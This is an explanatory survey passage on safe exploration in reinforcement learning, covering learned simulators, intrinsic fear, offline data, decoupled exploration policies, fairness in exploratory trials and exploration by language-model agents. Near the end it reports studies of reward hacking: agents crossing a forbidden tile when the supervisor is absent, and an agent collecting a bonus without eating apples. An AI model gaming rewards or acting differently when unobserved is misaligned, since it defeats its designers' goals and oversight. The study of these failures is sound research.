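Many tasks have no simulator, and often nobody can list in advance everything that counts as unsafe. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives driving a robot into a ditch and sending an embarrassing email to one's boss as examples of unsafe behaviour. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2020) proposed ReQueST, in which the agent learns its own simulator and a person judges what happens inside it.

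ReQueST first trains a dynamics model on recorded behaviour. This model is a neural network that predicts what the agent would observe after each action. It can then generate an imagined sequence of events, such as a robot driving onto a bridge and sliding. A person labels the states in the sequence as good, neutral or unsafe. ReQueST uses these labels to train a reward model, which predicts how the person would judge other states. It then uses the reward model to choose the next sequences to show. Once the person is satisfied, the agent uses the two models to plan its actions in the real environment.

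Because a person's time is limited, ReQueST searches for informative sequences to show them. Each must be likely under the dynamics model and score highly on one of four measures. The first is high predicted reward, which can expose behaviour that the reward model overrates. The second is low predicted reward, which often picks out suspected dangers for the person to confirm or correct. The third is how much the predictions of several copies of the reward model differ, and the fourth is how unlike the sequence is to those the person has already judged. Searching for sequences on which predictions differ resembles using an exploration bonus, except that the agent explores only in the dynamics model.

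Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game. The agent could ask about unsafe states without visiting them, and the reward model learned to recognise them from the answers. But the answers came from a program rather than a person, and the dynamics model learned from random exploration, which may have entered unsafe states.

### Falling off the edge in three dimensions

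*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced both the program and the random exploration with people. The agent saw a simulated arena from a first-person view and had to collect three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours moving around the arenas, with instructions to explore thoroughly but never fall. The dynamics model learned from the resulting 15,000 recordings. One contractor then spent ten hours judging 700 imagined clips by drawing a curve for each, which rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum near the edge. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the other 200 came from a search for very high or low predicted reward.

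For comparison, the researchers trained a standard agent by trial and error, with a reward of 1 per apple and a penalty of 1 for falling. It learned to collect all three apples, but only after more than 900 falls, even in the best case. Penalties of 5 and 10 kept it from learning the task. The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes the contractors made while recording. An agent that moved at random collected one apple on average and fell in about half of its episodes.

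Another version of the arena contained two blocks, and the distance between them set the agent's reward. Touching them counted as unsafe. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and barely did the task. Only agents trained with ReQueST did the task, though they touched the blocks more often than they fell off the edge in the other version.

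Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained an unsafe state and repeated the whole procedure, with new human judgments. The finished agent was about as safe as before. Its dynamics model had been trained without any examples of falls, but the agent could still avoid falling because the contractor had marked places near the edge as bad. So the recordings don't have to include the catastrophe if they show what comes before it and a person knows what that leads to.

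Some dangers come with no such warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there are almost no intermediate states between a safe grip and a broken cup. They suggest collecting data with plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises. Other tasks, such as helicopter aerobatics, may be too difficult for ordinary contractors to record. Careful flying around would not be enough, and an expert would have to demonstrate the manoeuvres.

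The method was also slow. Even with 50 machines working in parallel, the agent needed about 15 minutes to plan 900 steps in the arena, which is about 15 seconds of play.

### What the accident reports leave out

A company that already has accident reports and driving logs may not need new recordings. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of past data, without further interaction with the environment. Learning from logged accidents causes no new harm, and near misses add examples of how accidents begin.

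The difficulty is that a policy may choose actions that nobody in the data took. In a single situation $s$, the expected reward of policy $\pi$ is

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the average reward after action $a$. The logs allow an estimate of $r(s,a)$ only for actions that someone has tried in that situation or a similar one. Suppose drivers always avoided the bridge in frost, and a new policy would cross it on 20% of frosty trips. If a trip can score anywhere from −1,000 to 12, the logs alone leave the policy's expected reward uncertain by $0.2 \times 1{,}012$, or about 202 per trip. More logs from the same drivers wouldn't narrow this range.

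The designers can assume that untried actions are bad, which keeps the policy close to what people did before. They can instead assume that the bridge is as safe in frost as on other days, but this may be badly wrong, because the drivers had a reason to avoid it in frost. A thousand safe crossings in dry weather would make the bridge look harmless. Even for dry weather, those crossings are consistent with a crash risk of up to 0.3% per crossing, at the 95% confidence level.

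Near misses have a similar limitation. If a robot braked three metres before a pedestrian and stopped in time, the log shows that braking there was enough, but not what would have happened if it had braked a second later. Accidents may also involve dangers that are harder to notice, since a driver who sees ice can slow down and narrowly avoid a crash. An agent that learned mostly from near misses would then learn mainly about dangers that are easy to notice.

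Rahtz and colleagues also object that a designer with offline data but no simulator may have no way to estimate how safe the finished agent is without running it in the real world and risking an accident.

### Forgetting the crash

An agent that has data on a catastrophe at the start of training may not keep avoiding it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied deep Q-networks, which use a neural network for Q-learning. Such an agent usually trains on a store of recent experience. Once it avoids crashes, the records of earlier ones drop out of the store, and the network's estimates can drift until they again favor actions that lead to a crash. Saunders and colleagues saw the same thing in Pong.

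An agent that keeps all its past experience can still train on catastrophes too rarely. If it crashes 100 times early on and then acts safely for 10 million steps, crashes make up about one in 100,000 of its examples. With training batches of 32 examples, a crash appears about once in 3,000 updates.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple game. The agent moves left or right on a slope and earns more reward the higher it stands, but it falls off if it goes too far. It quickly learned to stop in time. With further training it went back to always moving right, and it kept falling periodically as long as training continued.

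Their remedy, called intrinsic fear, is a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is close. Whenever the agent has a catastrophe, the method permanently stores the last few states before it as examples of danger. It stores states from further back, and from uneventful stretches, as safe examples. The fear network trains on equal numbers of both, however rare catastrophes have become. Leaving out discounting, the value estimate for an action then moves towards

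$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $Q$ the estimated value of the actions available there, $F(s')$ the predicted danger between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ the strength of the fear. In the slope game $\lambda$ was 40, so a state with a predicted danger of 0.5 reduced the target by 20, while the reward for a turn was never above 1.

In the slope game, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying the stored catastrophes more often didn't help. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the warning had to cover the last 20 steps before a catastrophe, because a warning five steps ahead came too late to prevent it.

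Results on Atari games were mixed. In *Asteroids*, agents with intrinsic fear lost fewer lives and scored higher. In *Freeway*, they learned a game in which the ordinary agent never earned any reward. In *Seaquest*, they scored higher but lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have traded lives for points, which would mean it still recognized the danger.

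Training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states also exaggerates the danger. Suppose one state in 1,000 is dangerous, and every dangerous state has a feature that 10% of safe states also have. A state with that feature is dangerous about 1% of the time, but a network trained on the balanced mixture would estimate about 91%. Designers may want this extra caution, and it does little harm if a good policy rarely enters such states. Lipton and colleagues prove that with rewards between 0 and 1, a policy trained with an accurate fear model loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ in average reward, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the best policy is in a danger zone. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 at the strength of 0.5 used in the Atari games, but the limit rises to 0.4 at a strength of 40.

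The danger examples in these experiments all came from the agent's own catastrophes. In principle, a designer could fill the store with accident reports or simulated crashes before the agent acts. The fear network would then detect dangers resembling those examples, but it might rate the icy bridge as safe if none involved ice.

### Practising on copied websites

An agent that books travel or edits records on live websites can send unwanted messages or change other people's data while it learns. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, avoid this by having a language model build a working copy of each site. (Language-model agents that train on live systems are the subject of a later section.)

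Their system, VeriEnv, gives screenshots of a website to a coding agent based on GPT-5.2. The coding agent writes the pages, the program behind them and a database, then tries out the copy in a browser and repairs what doesn't work. A language model also writes practice tasks, each with a program that checks the result. In one task, the practising agent has to find the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio, and the checking program looks up the correct answer in the database, which the practising agent can't access directly. Copying a site and preparing its tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, and the researchers produced 7,400 tasks on 149 sites.

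The researchers trained two small language models on 97 of the copies. Each model attempted the tasks many times and was then trained to imitate only its attempts that passed the checks. The researchers tested the models on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of realistic websites that run in isolation, and on Mind2Web-Online, which uses real websites.

| Model | WebArena-Lite, before and after | Real websites, before and after |
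|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.9% → 13.9% | 13.2% → 20.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.0% → 12.7% | 11.4% → 24.6% |

Some of the skill therefore carried over to real sites. Chae and colleagues argue that differences between the copy and the original matter less for copied websites than for robot simulators, provided that the copy reproduces how the site works. But the gains were uneven. On the hard tasks on real websites, Qwen's success rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. This is consistent with solving three tasks instead of five, so the fall may be due to chance. LLaMA trained on existing agent datasets reached 24.1%, nearly the same as with VeriEnv, though Chae and colleagues suspect that those datasets overlapped with the test.

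The copies had flaws that matter for safety. In a small human evaluation, 90% of the tested functions worked, but the checking programs were right about success in only 76% of cases. Most errors arose when a reset refilled the database with different contents, and Chae and colleagues report that rerunning the checks fixes them. The coding agent failed to produce a usable copy for 39 of 136 sites.

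VeriEnv protects real websites while the agent practises, but this doesn't in itself teach the agent what would harm them. The results are success rates, so an agent that found the apartment but also cancelled somebody's booking could still count as successful. Chae and colleagues note that the checks could include safety rules. But they deliberately gave the checking programs no access to payments, login mechanisms or personal data, where mistakes can be among the most damaging on a real website.

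### When nobody has put the ice in

Suppose the delivery robot trains in a simulated city where bridges never freeze. After a million simulated trips it has learned to drive fast over every bridge, and on the first frosty morning it drives just as fast over a real one. Importance sampling can't help, because a crash on ice has zero probability in the simulator and so can't be sampled more often. The CoinRun agent failed in a similar way when researchers moved the coin.

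A model with small errors can be dangerous too, because an agent that plans with it favors actions that the model wrongly predicts will go well. At each decision, the agent of Rahtz and colleagues imagined 128 random sequences of actions and chose the one with the highest predicted reward. If the model wrongly showed just 1% of sequences as safe and very rewarding, at least one of them would be among the 128 about 72% of the time, and the agent would probably choose it. Their agent did exploit a different kind of error. The researchers had added a bonus meant to reward eating an apple, but the agent received it whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped. It learned to walk up to an apple, turn sharply away and look back, collecting the bonus repeatedly without eating anything.

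Rahtz and colleagues hoped designers could check an agent inside the learned model before letting it act, but their model was not accurate enough. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. The reward model's error on held-out judgments was also a poor predictor of the agent's performance, so the researchers chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena. They note that this isn't possible in a real-world task, where each unsafe candidate agent could cause an accident.

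Testing a simulator against reality also takes far longer than using it. Importance sampling cut the simulated trips in the driving example from 25 million to 5,000. But ruling out a real crash risk of one in a million with reasonable confidence still takes about 3 million real trips without a crash, as it did for the delivery robot. TeraSim can use existing crash records because people have driven ordinary cars for over a century, but no comparable records exist for a new kind of robot or for mistakes that only a robot would make.

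## Does it help to give data collection its own policy or its own episodes?

Some of a new kind of robot's mistakes will only show up in the real world, so some exploration may have to happen there. Designers can still separate it from ordinary work by training one policy to collect data and another to do the task, or by setting aside whole episodes for exploration and judging them by how much they add to later reward.

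### One policy collects, another learns

In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) train an exploring policy in the usual way, on task reward plus a weighted bonus. They log its experience with only the task reward and train a second policy, the task policy, on this log. The bonus is not part of the task policy's objective, so a badly chosen weight can harm that policy only by making the data worse.

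The bonus kept the delivery robot beside the coin-toss screen on the route worth 6 forever. Its log records a reward of 6 on that route and 10 on the known route. As long as the log contains some trips on each, a task policy trained on it will prefer the known route, and the company can deploy that policy without losing any reward. But the robot still lost 4 on every trip along the lower-reward route while collecting the data. Here the exploring policy chooses all the actions during training, whereas EIPO's two policies take turns.

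Schäfer and colleagues tested the method in two small environments. In DeepSea, the agent moves down a grid one row at a time. It reaches the goal only if it moves right in every row, and each move right slightly reduces its reward. With ten rows, a random agent succeeds about once in 1,000 episodes, and with thirty rows, about once in a billion. In Hallway, the agent walks along a corridor to a goal and earns more by staying there. In some versions the corridor continues past the goal, so a bonus for new states draws the agent away from the goal.

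On the ten-row DeepSea, two of the three decoupled algorithms came close to the best possible score for almost every bonus weight between 0.01 and 100. In Hallway, no algorithm learned much when the weight was very large or very small, though decoupling helped slightly. In a few of the harder tasks, the task policy reached high scores in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best ordinary agents. In others it was worse. On the twenty-row DeepSea, the best ordinary agent averaged 0.74 over training, while the best decoupled agent averaged 0.42.

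These scores are for the task policy, which the researchers tested separately from the exploring policy. In one experiment, they trained the exploring policy on the bonus alone. It never earned much task reward in DeepSea, yet the task policy learned to solve the task from its data. If low reward had meant real losses, the exploring policy would have kept incurring them throughout training, and the task policy's excellent score would not have reflected them.

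### Learning from trips it would not have made

The task policy has to learn from behaviour that isn't its own. Two of the decoupled algorithms correct for this with importance weights, the device that let testers estimate crash rates from altered traffic. Each logged action $a$ in state $s$ counts in proportion to

$$\rho(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{task}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{explore}}(a\mid s)}.$$

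Suppose the exploring policy takes the known route on 2% of trips and the task policy would take it on 98%. A logged trip on the known route then gets a weight of 49, and one on the new route gets a weight of 1/49. In a log of 100 trips, the two on the known route carry 98% of the total weight. If one of them ran into a traffic jam, that trip would make up almost half of the weighted data the task policy learns from.

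Schäfer and colleagues found that sudden drops in the task policy's score seemed to coincide with unstable weights. Capping the weights gave similar results. Their third algorithm used Q-learning, which doesn't need these weights, but its average score was about zero or lower in every Hallway task.

Penalizing differences between the two policies did help. It kept them similar and made the scores steadier, even when the exploring policy learned from the bonus alone. But the penalty also reduces the separation, since an exploring policy that has to stay close to the task policy can't try very different things.

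Mismatch also matters for safety because the task policy never acts during training. If it overestimates the value of an action that the exploring policy rarely takes, the error may go uncorrected until deployment. Accident logs pose the same difficulty, but here the designers can use the exploring policy to collect more data.

### When exploring first costs reward

Setting aside episodes for data collection requires an agent that can carry information from one episode to the next. Meta-reinforcement learning can train such an agent if it gets several attempts at each new environment, as in LaMer's trials. The common approach is to train a single policy to maximise total reward across all the attempts, which in principle rewards early exploration whenever the information gained raises later reward by more than the exploration gives up.

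In practice, training may never get that far. The robot with a known route worth 5 and a 0.3 chance of a route worth 10 could expect 16 over three trips if it explored first, compared with 15 if it didn't. That assumes it always uses what it has learned. Suppose that after exploring it picks the better route with probability $p$ and the worse one otherwise. Exploring then yields

$$0.3\,\big(10 + 2(5+5p)\big) + 0.7\,(2\times 5p) = 6 + 10p,$$

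which beats 15 only if $p$ is above 0.9. An untrained agent with $p = 0.5$ gets 11. Training therefore teaches it not to explore, and an agent that doesn't explore gets no practice in using what exploring would reveal.

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, describe a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen has no incentive to look for ingredients until it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it finds them. Their method, DREAM, avoids this by giving each training kitchen an identification number. The cooking policy learns with the number as an input, so it can memorise where things are without exploring. Training also compresses the number into a code $z$ that keeps only the information the cooking policy needs, such as where the flour is but not the colour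 of the walls.

A separate exploring policy, which doesn't get the number, then learns to find out what the code contains. Its reward for a step is

$$r^{\text{exp}}_t = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log q(z\mid \tau_{:t+1}) - \log q(z\mid \tau_{:t})\right] - c,$$

where $\tau_{:t}$ is what it has observed so far, $q$ is a network that predicts the code from those observations, and $c$ is a small charge for time. Opening a fridge that narrows four equally likely layouts down to two earns one bit. The sum telescopes, so the agent can't collect more by going round in circles. In a new kitchen, it explores for one episode, and the cooking policy works from the predicted code afterwards.

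In one test, coloured buses led to unknown places near the possible goals, and grey buses led nowhere useful. DREAM's agent rode all the coloured buses in its first episode and ignored the grey ones. Without the compression, the agent wasted its exploration on grey buses. Two of the single-policy methods earned no more than an agent that doesn't explore. In a three-dimensional test, a sign behind a barrier gave the colour of the object to collect. The right object earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so guessing among three equally likely colours would lose a third of a point on average. The single-policy agents never learned to read the sign and avoided all the objects, while DREAM's agent read it and solved the task.

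Liu and colleagues prove that DREAM's separate objectives lead to the best possible result if the exploring episode is long enough and the environment is ergodic, which rules out traps. They note that extra exploring episodes can replace ergodicity, but this works only if each one starts from a reset. DREAM maximises only the reward of the later episodes, so a crash in the exploring episode would not count against it and might even be informative.

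### Two policies joined after training

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) trains separate policies for exploring and exploiting, and accounts for the reward lost to exploring only after training. The exploit policy learns to earn as much reward as it can in one episode, given a record of earlier exploring. The explore policy learns to produce episodes after which the exploit policy scores higher than before. Once both are trained, Norman and Clune test different numbers $k$ of exploring episodes and keep the one with the highest total reward.

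They chose tasks in which exploring loses reward at first. In the Dark Treasure Rooms, the agent moves blindly around a grid, and each hidden location gives a reward drawn evenly from −4 to 2, so a first visit averages −1. One location in three has a positive reward, and these rewards average 1. A first visit therefore adds an expected 1/3 to each later episode, and it takes more than three later episodes for the gains to exceed the initial loss.

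| Task | First-Explore | Best single-policy meta-learner |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with one arm that always pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 |
| Dark Treasure Rooms | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Maze where 70% of the prizes are penalties | 0.47 | 0.07 |

In the bandit, four of five training runs of the single-policy method learned to pull the safe arm all 100 times, for a total reward of exactly 50. When the researchers lowered that arm's reward to zero, the same method learned to explore and did well. A similar change to the treasure rooms also helped the single-policy methods considerably. This is good evidence that the immediate loss of reward from exploring caused the failure, since the need for memory and exploration stayed the same.

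The same pressure that kept those agents from learning also kept them safe. In the maze, two of the three single-policy methods produced agents that spun in place and never hit a penalty. First-Explore removes that pressure. Norman and Clune warn that their explore policy does not avoid negative rewards, so penalising unsafe actions has little effect on it. A robot chef trying a new recipe might endanger people despite the penalties. They suggest adding a separate safety penalty when training the explore policy, and argue that this could be safer than ordinary learning because the agent would already tend to avoid dangerous actions when it entered a new home. That is plausible if the agent was trained on those dangers somewhere harmless, such as a simulator, but they did not test it.

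First-Explore might appeal to a safety engineer because its designers fix the number of exploring episodes before the agent enters a new environment (two out of ten in the treasure rooms), which they can't do with a bonus. If each exploring episode carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, two episodes carry a risk of about 2% in each new home, but that still adds up to about 20 catastrophes across 1,000 homes.

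### Language models with three attempts

LaMer (December 2025) uses one policy both to explore and to do the task. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, on MineSweeper and on Webshop, a simulated online shop. They compared the result with the same model trained one attempt at a time by the strongest of four ordinary methods, with the same number of attempts per training update. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

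| Task | Ordinary training | LaMer |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6, 43.6, 44.1 | 42.4, 52.0, 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0, 54.9, 55.1 | 44.1, 66.4, 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4, 74.6, 75.2 | 67.8, 84.4, 89.1 |

Exploring makes LaMer's agent less successful on the first attempt at MineSweeper and Webshop. On MineSweeper, its success rate is 7.9 percentage points lower than the ordinary agent's on the first attempt but 19.3 points higher by the third. The ordinary agent is therefore the better choice for someone who needs the task done right the first time. On two types of household task left out of training, LaMer's agent succeeded more often than the ordinary agent, by 81% to 58% on one and 50% to 36% on the other. Training LaMer's agent took about twice as long, because attempts within a trial have to run one after another.

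LaMer's success does not contradict Norman and Clune, although it trains one policy on the combined reward of several attempts. Exploring probably sacrifices little enough reward in these tasks for training to get past the early stage. A failed attempt means a lost game or a wrong item in a simulated basket, and the next attempt starts again from the same position. Jiang and colleagues also found that a weight of 0.6 on later attempts worked best for Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 for MineSweeper, so the designers still have to tune this trade-off.

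### One trip in a hundred

Suppose a delivery company has 1,000 users who each order once a day, and it sets aside one trip in a hundred for exploring. Ten trips a day then take the new route, worth 6 instead of 10. The company loses 40 a day, or 0.04 per user on average, but the ten users on those trips bear the whole loss.

If each exploratory trip also carries a 1% risk of a catastrophic crash, the chance of at least one crash in a day is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. If the company instead let every trip take the new route with probability 0.01, each of the 1,000 trips would carry a crash risk of one in 10,000, and the daily chance of at least one crash would be 9.5%. Either way, the company should expect ten crashes in 100 days.

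Giving data collection its own episodes changes how many trips the company has to watch. Ten known trips a day can each have a safety driver, a lower speed limit or a street closed to pedestrians. If these measures cut the risk per trip to 0.1%, the company should expect one crash in 100 days instead of ten, though the chance of at least one is still 63%. The robot may also learn little from slow trips on empty streets about fast ones on busy streets.

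The calculation leaves out the other 990 trips. Their safety depends on the task policy, which was trained partly on trips it would not have made. If this mismatch added a crash risk of one in 10,000 to each ordinary trip, it would add about as many crashes as the exploratory trips caused without the safety measures, and a company that monitored only the exploratory trips could miss half of the added crashes.

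Websites have long used this kind of arrangement. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (2010), which tested methods for choosing news articles on Yahoo!'s front page, describes the common practice of randomly assigning each visit to one of two "buckets". A learning algorithm runs in the learning bucket, while visitors in the deployment bucket, which is usually much larger, see whatever the algorithm currently rates best. Of the three algorithms compared, the one with the lowest estimated click rate in the learning bucket (1.05 on the paper's scale) had the highest in deployment (1.65). The one with the highest rate in the learning bucket (1.38) had a rate of 1.43 in deployment. If those rates stay fixed, the first algorithm gets more clicks overall than the second as long as the learning bucket receives less than about 40% of visits.

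### Who gets the exploratory trips

The company also has to decide whether the ten users are the same people every day. If it draws them afresh each day, a user makes one exploratory trip in 100 days on average, loses 4 and has about a 1% chance of a crash. If the same ten users explore every day, each of them loses 400 and has a 63% chance of at least one crash. The expected number of crashes is ten either way.

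Yahoo! used both kinds of assignment, by page view and by browser cookie. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), each page view had some chance of getting a randomly chosen article, so a visitor who refreshed the page might be out of the experiment again. One week in May 2009 produced about 36 million such events. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes grouping visitors by cookie, the small file a site uses to recognise a browser. Everyone whose cookie began with "a", for example, could get the same policy on every visit until the cookie changed. The choice mattered little for news, because a dull headline hardly hurts anyone, but it would matter a great deal for drug doses.

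Even a fair draw gives some people worse routes for the benefit of others. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. Somebody who orders a single delivery and gets the slow route never benefits from the data. The paper also considers how the presence of a majority group can affect the rewards of a minority. It finds that under one standard model these harms essentially vanish if the users are diverse enough and the system gives each of them what currently looks best, because their differences supply varied data. The system would then not need exploratory trips, but it would not try a route that looks bad for everyone.

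*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) studies how to divide the reward lost to exploration between groups, for instance in a trial that adjusts drug doses to each patient's characteristics as it runs. An ordinary learning algorithm minimises total regret, regardless of how that regret is divided between groups. If two groups of 500 users could supply equally useful data about a route, such an algorithm would rate sending all ten exploratory trips to one group as highly as sending five to each.

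Medical research has institutions for these questions. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1979 followed notorious abuses, and argues that social media and generative AI now constantly experiment on people without comparable checks. Its examples include tests of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, where people may find it hard to refuse. *Exploring or Exploiting?*, by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, considers the matter urgent because systems that experiment autonomously are entering transport and healthcare, on which large populations depend.

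Separate episodes make some of those checks practical. A company can tell ten users that today's trip is exploratory, let them decline, and pay each of them the 4 they lose, for a total of 40 a day. It can't easily ask for consent to a random action that might occur at any point in any trip. But volunteers may differ from other users, and the data will then fit the others less well. The payment also only compensates users for a late parcel, while the person most at risk on the new route may be a pedestrian who never consented.

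## How does the trade-off change when the learner is a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a language model whose output includes commands, such as a move in a game or a click on a web page, that a program carries out. The model picks its words partly at random, so it can respond differently each time it gets the same task, and reinforcement learning uses the differences to train it. Every attempt therefore explores a little, so exploratory attempts can't be separated from the rest, as they can when a company sets aside ten exploratory trips a day.

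### Several attempts at one task

A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, write the credit for attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. $R_i$ is the total reward of the attempt, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group are spread. Training makes attempts with positive credit more likely. If one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, it gets a credit of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four do equally well, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

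A strategy that the model never tries gets no credit either. If the model would use some strategy once in 1,000 attempts, a group of four attempts includes it about 0.4% of the time. Training strengthens whichever of the usual strategies does best, so the rare one may become even rarer before the model tries it. GRPO usually adds a penalty for moving far from the original model, which also favors the original strategies. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, mentions a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30, meaning that its choices lost most of their variety.

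A language model's prior knowledge helps it lose less reward while exploring. When asked to book a hotel, it starts with a sensible action and avoids many obviously bad ones, whereas an untrained network clicks at random. But the same knowledge also makes all its attempts similar.

Dividing by the standard deviation creates a separate problem when catastrophes are rare. Suppose four attempts at a delivery score 10, 10, 10 and 6, with the 6 going to a slow trip. The slow trip gets a credit of −1.73. If it had ended in a crash scoring −1,000, its credit would still be −1.73, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between that score and the others.

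Suppose a new route gives a reward of 12 but has a 1% risk of that crash, so its average reward is about 1.9, compared with 10 for the known route. Suppose also that two attempts in each group take each route. About 98 groups in 100 see no crash, and in those groups each attempt on the new route gets a credit of +1. The average credit for the new route is still about +0.97 when the groups with crashes are included, so training keeps making that route more likely. Raising the penalty to −10,000 would hardly change this average. Without the division, the average credit would be about −4, and training would make the new route less likely.

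### Rewarding the model for looking around

Designers have begun to add exploration incentives to this kind of training, and some of these incentives lower the success rate on a single attempt, as LaMer did on MineSweeper. Ye and colleagues list facts that a competent explorer should discover in each environment, such as which places it can reach and which objects it can use. In an exploring episode the model has no task, and its reward is the share of the list that it covers. They trained the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B in a simulated household, a simulated science laboratory and a crafting game. The table gives the trained agent's average success rates when it goes straight to the task and when it first explores freely and writes itself a summary.

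| Training | Straight to the task | After exploring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| Task reward only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Exploration reward only | 39.0% | 43.1% |
| Five task attempts for each exploring one | 70.9% | 73.1% |

Training only on exploration lowered single-attempt success by 29 percentage points compared with training only on the task. Mixing the two raised success slightly, even though one training attempt in six earned no task reward. A likely reason is that mixed training taught the agent to react when something fails. In failed episodes, the task-only agent repeated actions 63% of the time and never recovered from an error, while the agent with mixed training repeated them 25% of the time and recovered in 20% of cases.

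Ordinary task training can also make a model explore less. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, covered 28.5% of the listed facts before such training and 18.8% after it. Compared with no exploration, the untrained Qwen3-4B's success rate fell by 2.2 points when it worked from a summary of its own exploration. Its success rate rose by 8.6 points when it worked from a summary of exploration by Claude Opus 4.5, which covered 89.5% of the facts.

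The coverage reward does not penalize damage, and the success rates would not measure it. This is harmless in a simulated kitchen, but an agent with 100 free steps in somebody's email account might send messages to learn what the send button does.

### When too little exploration is the danger

An agent that stops exploring too early can also do harm if the first plan that works is unsafe. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, tested how early language models stop. They gave each model a fixed number of queries and scored it by the best result it found, so a bad query did no harm beyond using up one of those queries.

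In the first of three puzzles, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. In the second, it searches a tree in which some branches start well and then stall, while the best ones start badly and keep improving. In the third, it looks for true-or-false settings that satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible. Much of the score depends on one combination, and partial successes don't help the model find it.

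With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 0.85, 0.58 and 0.68 of the maximum on the three puzzles. Simple search programs a few lines long reached 0.94, 0.94 and 0.77. The program for the first puzzle uses 80% of its queries on points spread across the range and the rest near the best point so far. The models tended to settle near an early peak, or to follow one branch to its end regardless of the rewards along it. More queries helped them only modestly. On the tree, GPT-5 reached 0.77 with 60 queries, while the simple program reached 0.97.

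Caution can't explain these results, because trying a bad option carried no penalty and the instructions were to maximise the score. JafariRaviz and colleagues found that splitting the same budget among several independent runs improved the scores, although they prove that this can't beat the best possible single run. Periodically replacing the history with a summary also helped. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5 and may explore better.

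Nothing in those puzzles was dangerous. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied the same failure in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In some of these grids, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao turned the grids into text and used GRPO, with four attempts per group, to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

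In the Absent Supervisor grid, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes and deducts 30 from the agent's reward for crossing it. The hidden score includes this penalty whether or not the supervisor is present. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports that an unsupervised agent that takes the shortcut receives a reward of 47 but a hidden score of 17, while the safe detour earns 41 on both measures.

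Çağatan and Zhao report that the models never discovered the safe path during training. They found the shortcut at once, and GRPO reinforced it because it scored higher than the more varied attempts in each group. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model ended with a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The largest model, whose training had not fully converged, reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. By Gallego's figures, an agent that always takes the shortcut can't have a hidden score above 17, so the largest model had probably begun to take the detour in some episodes.

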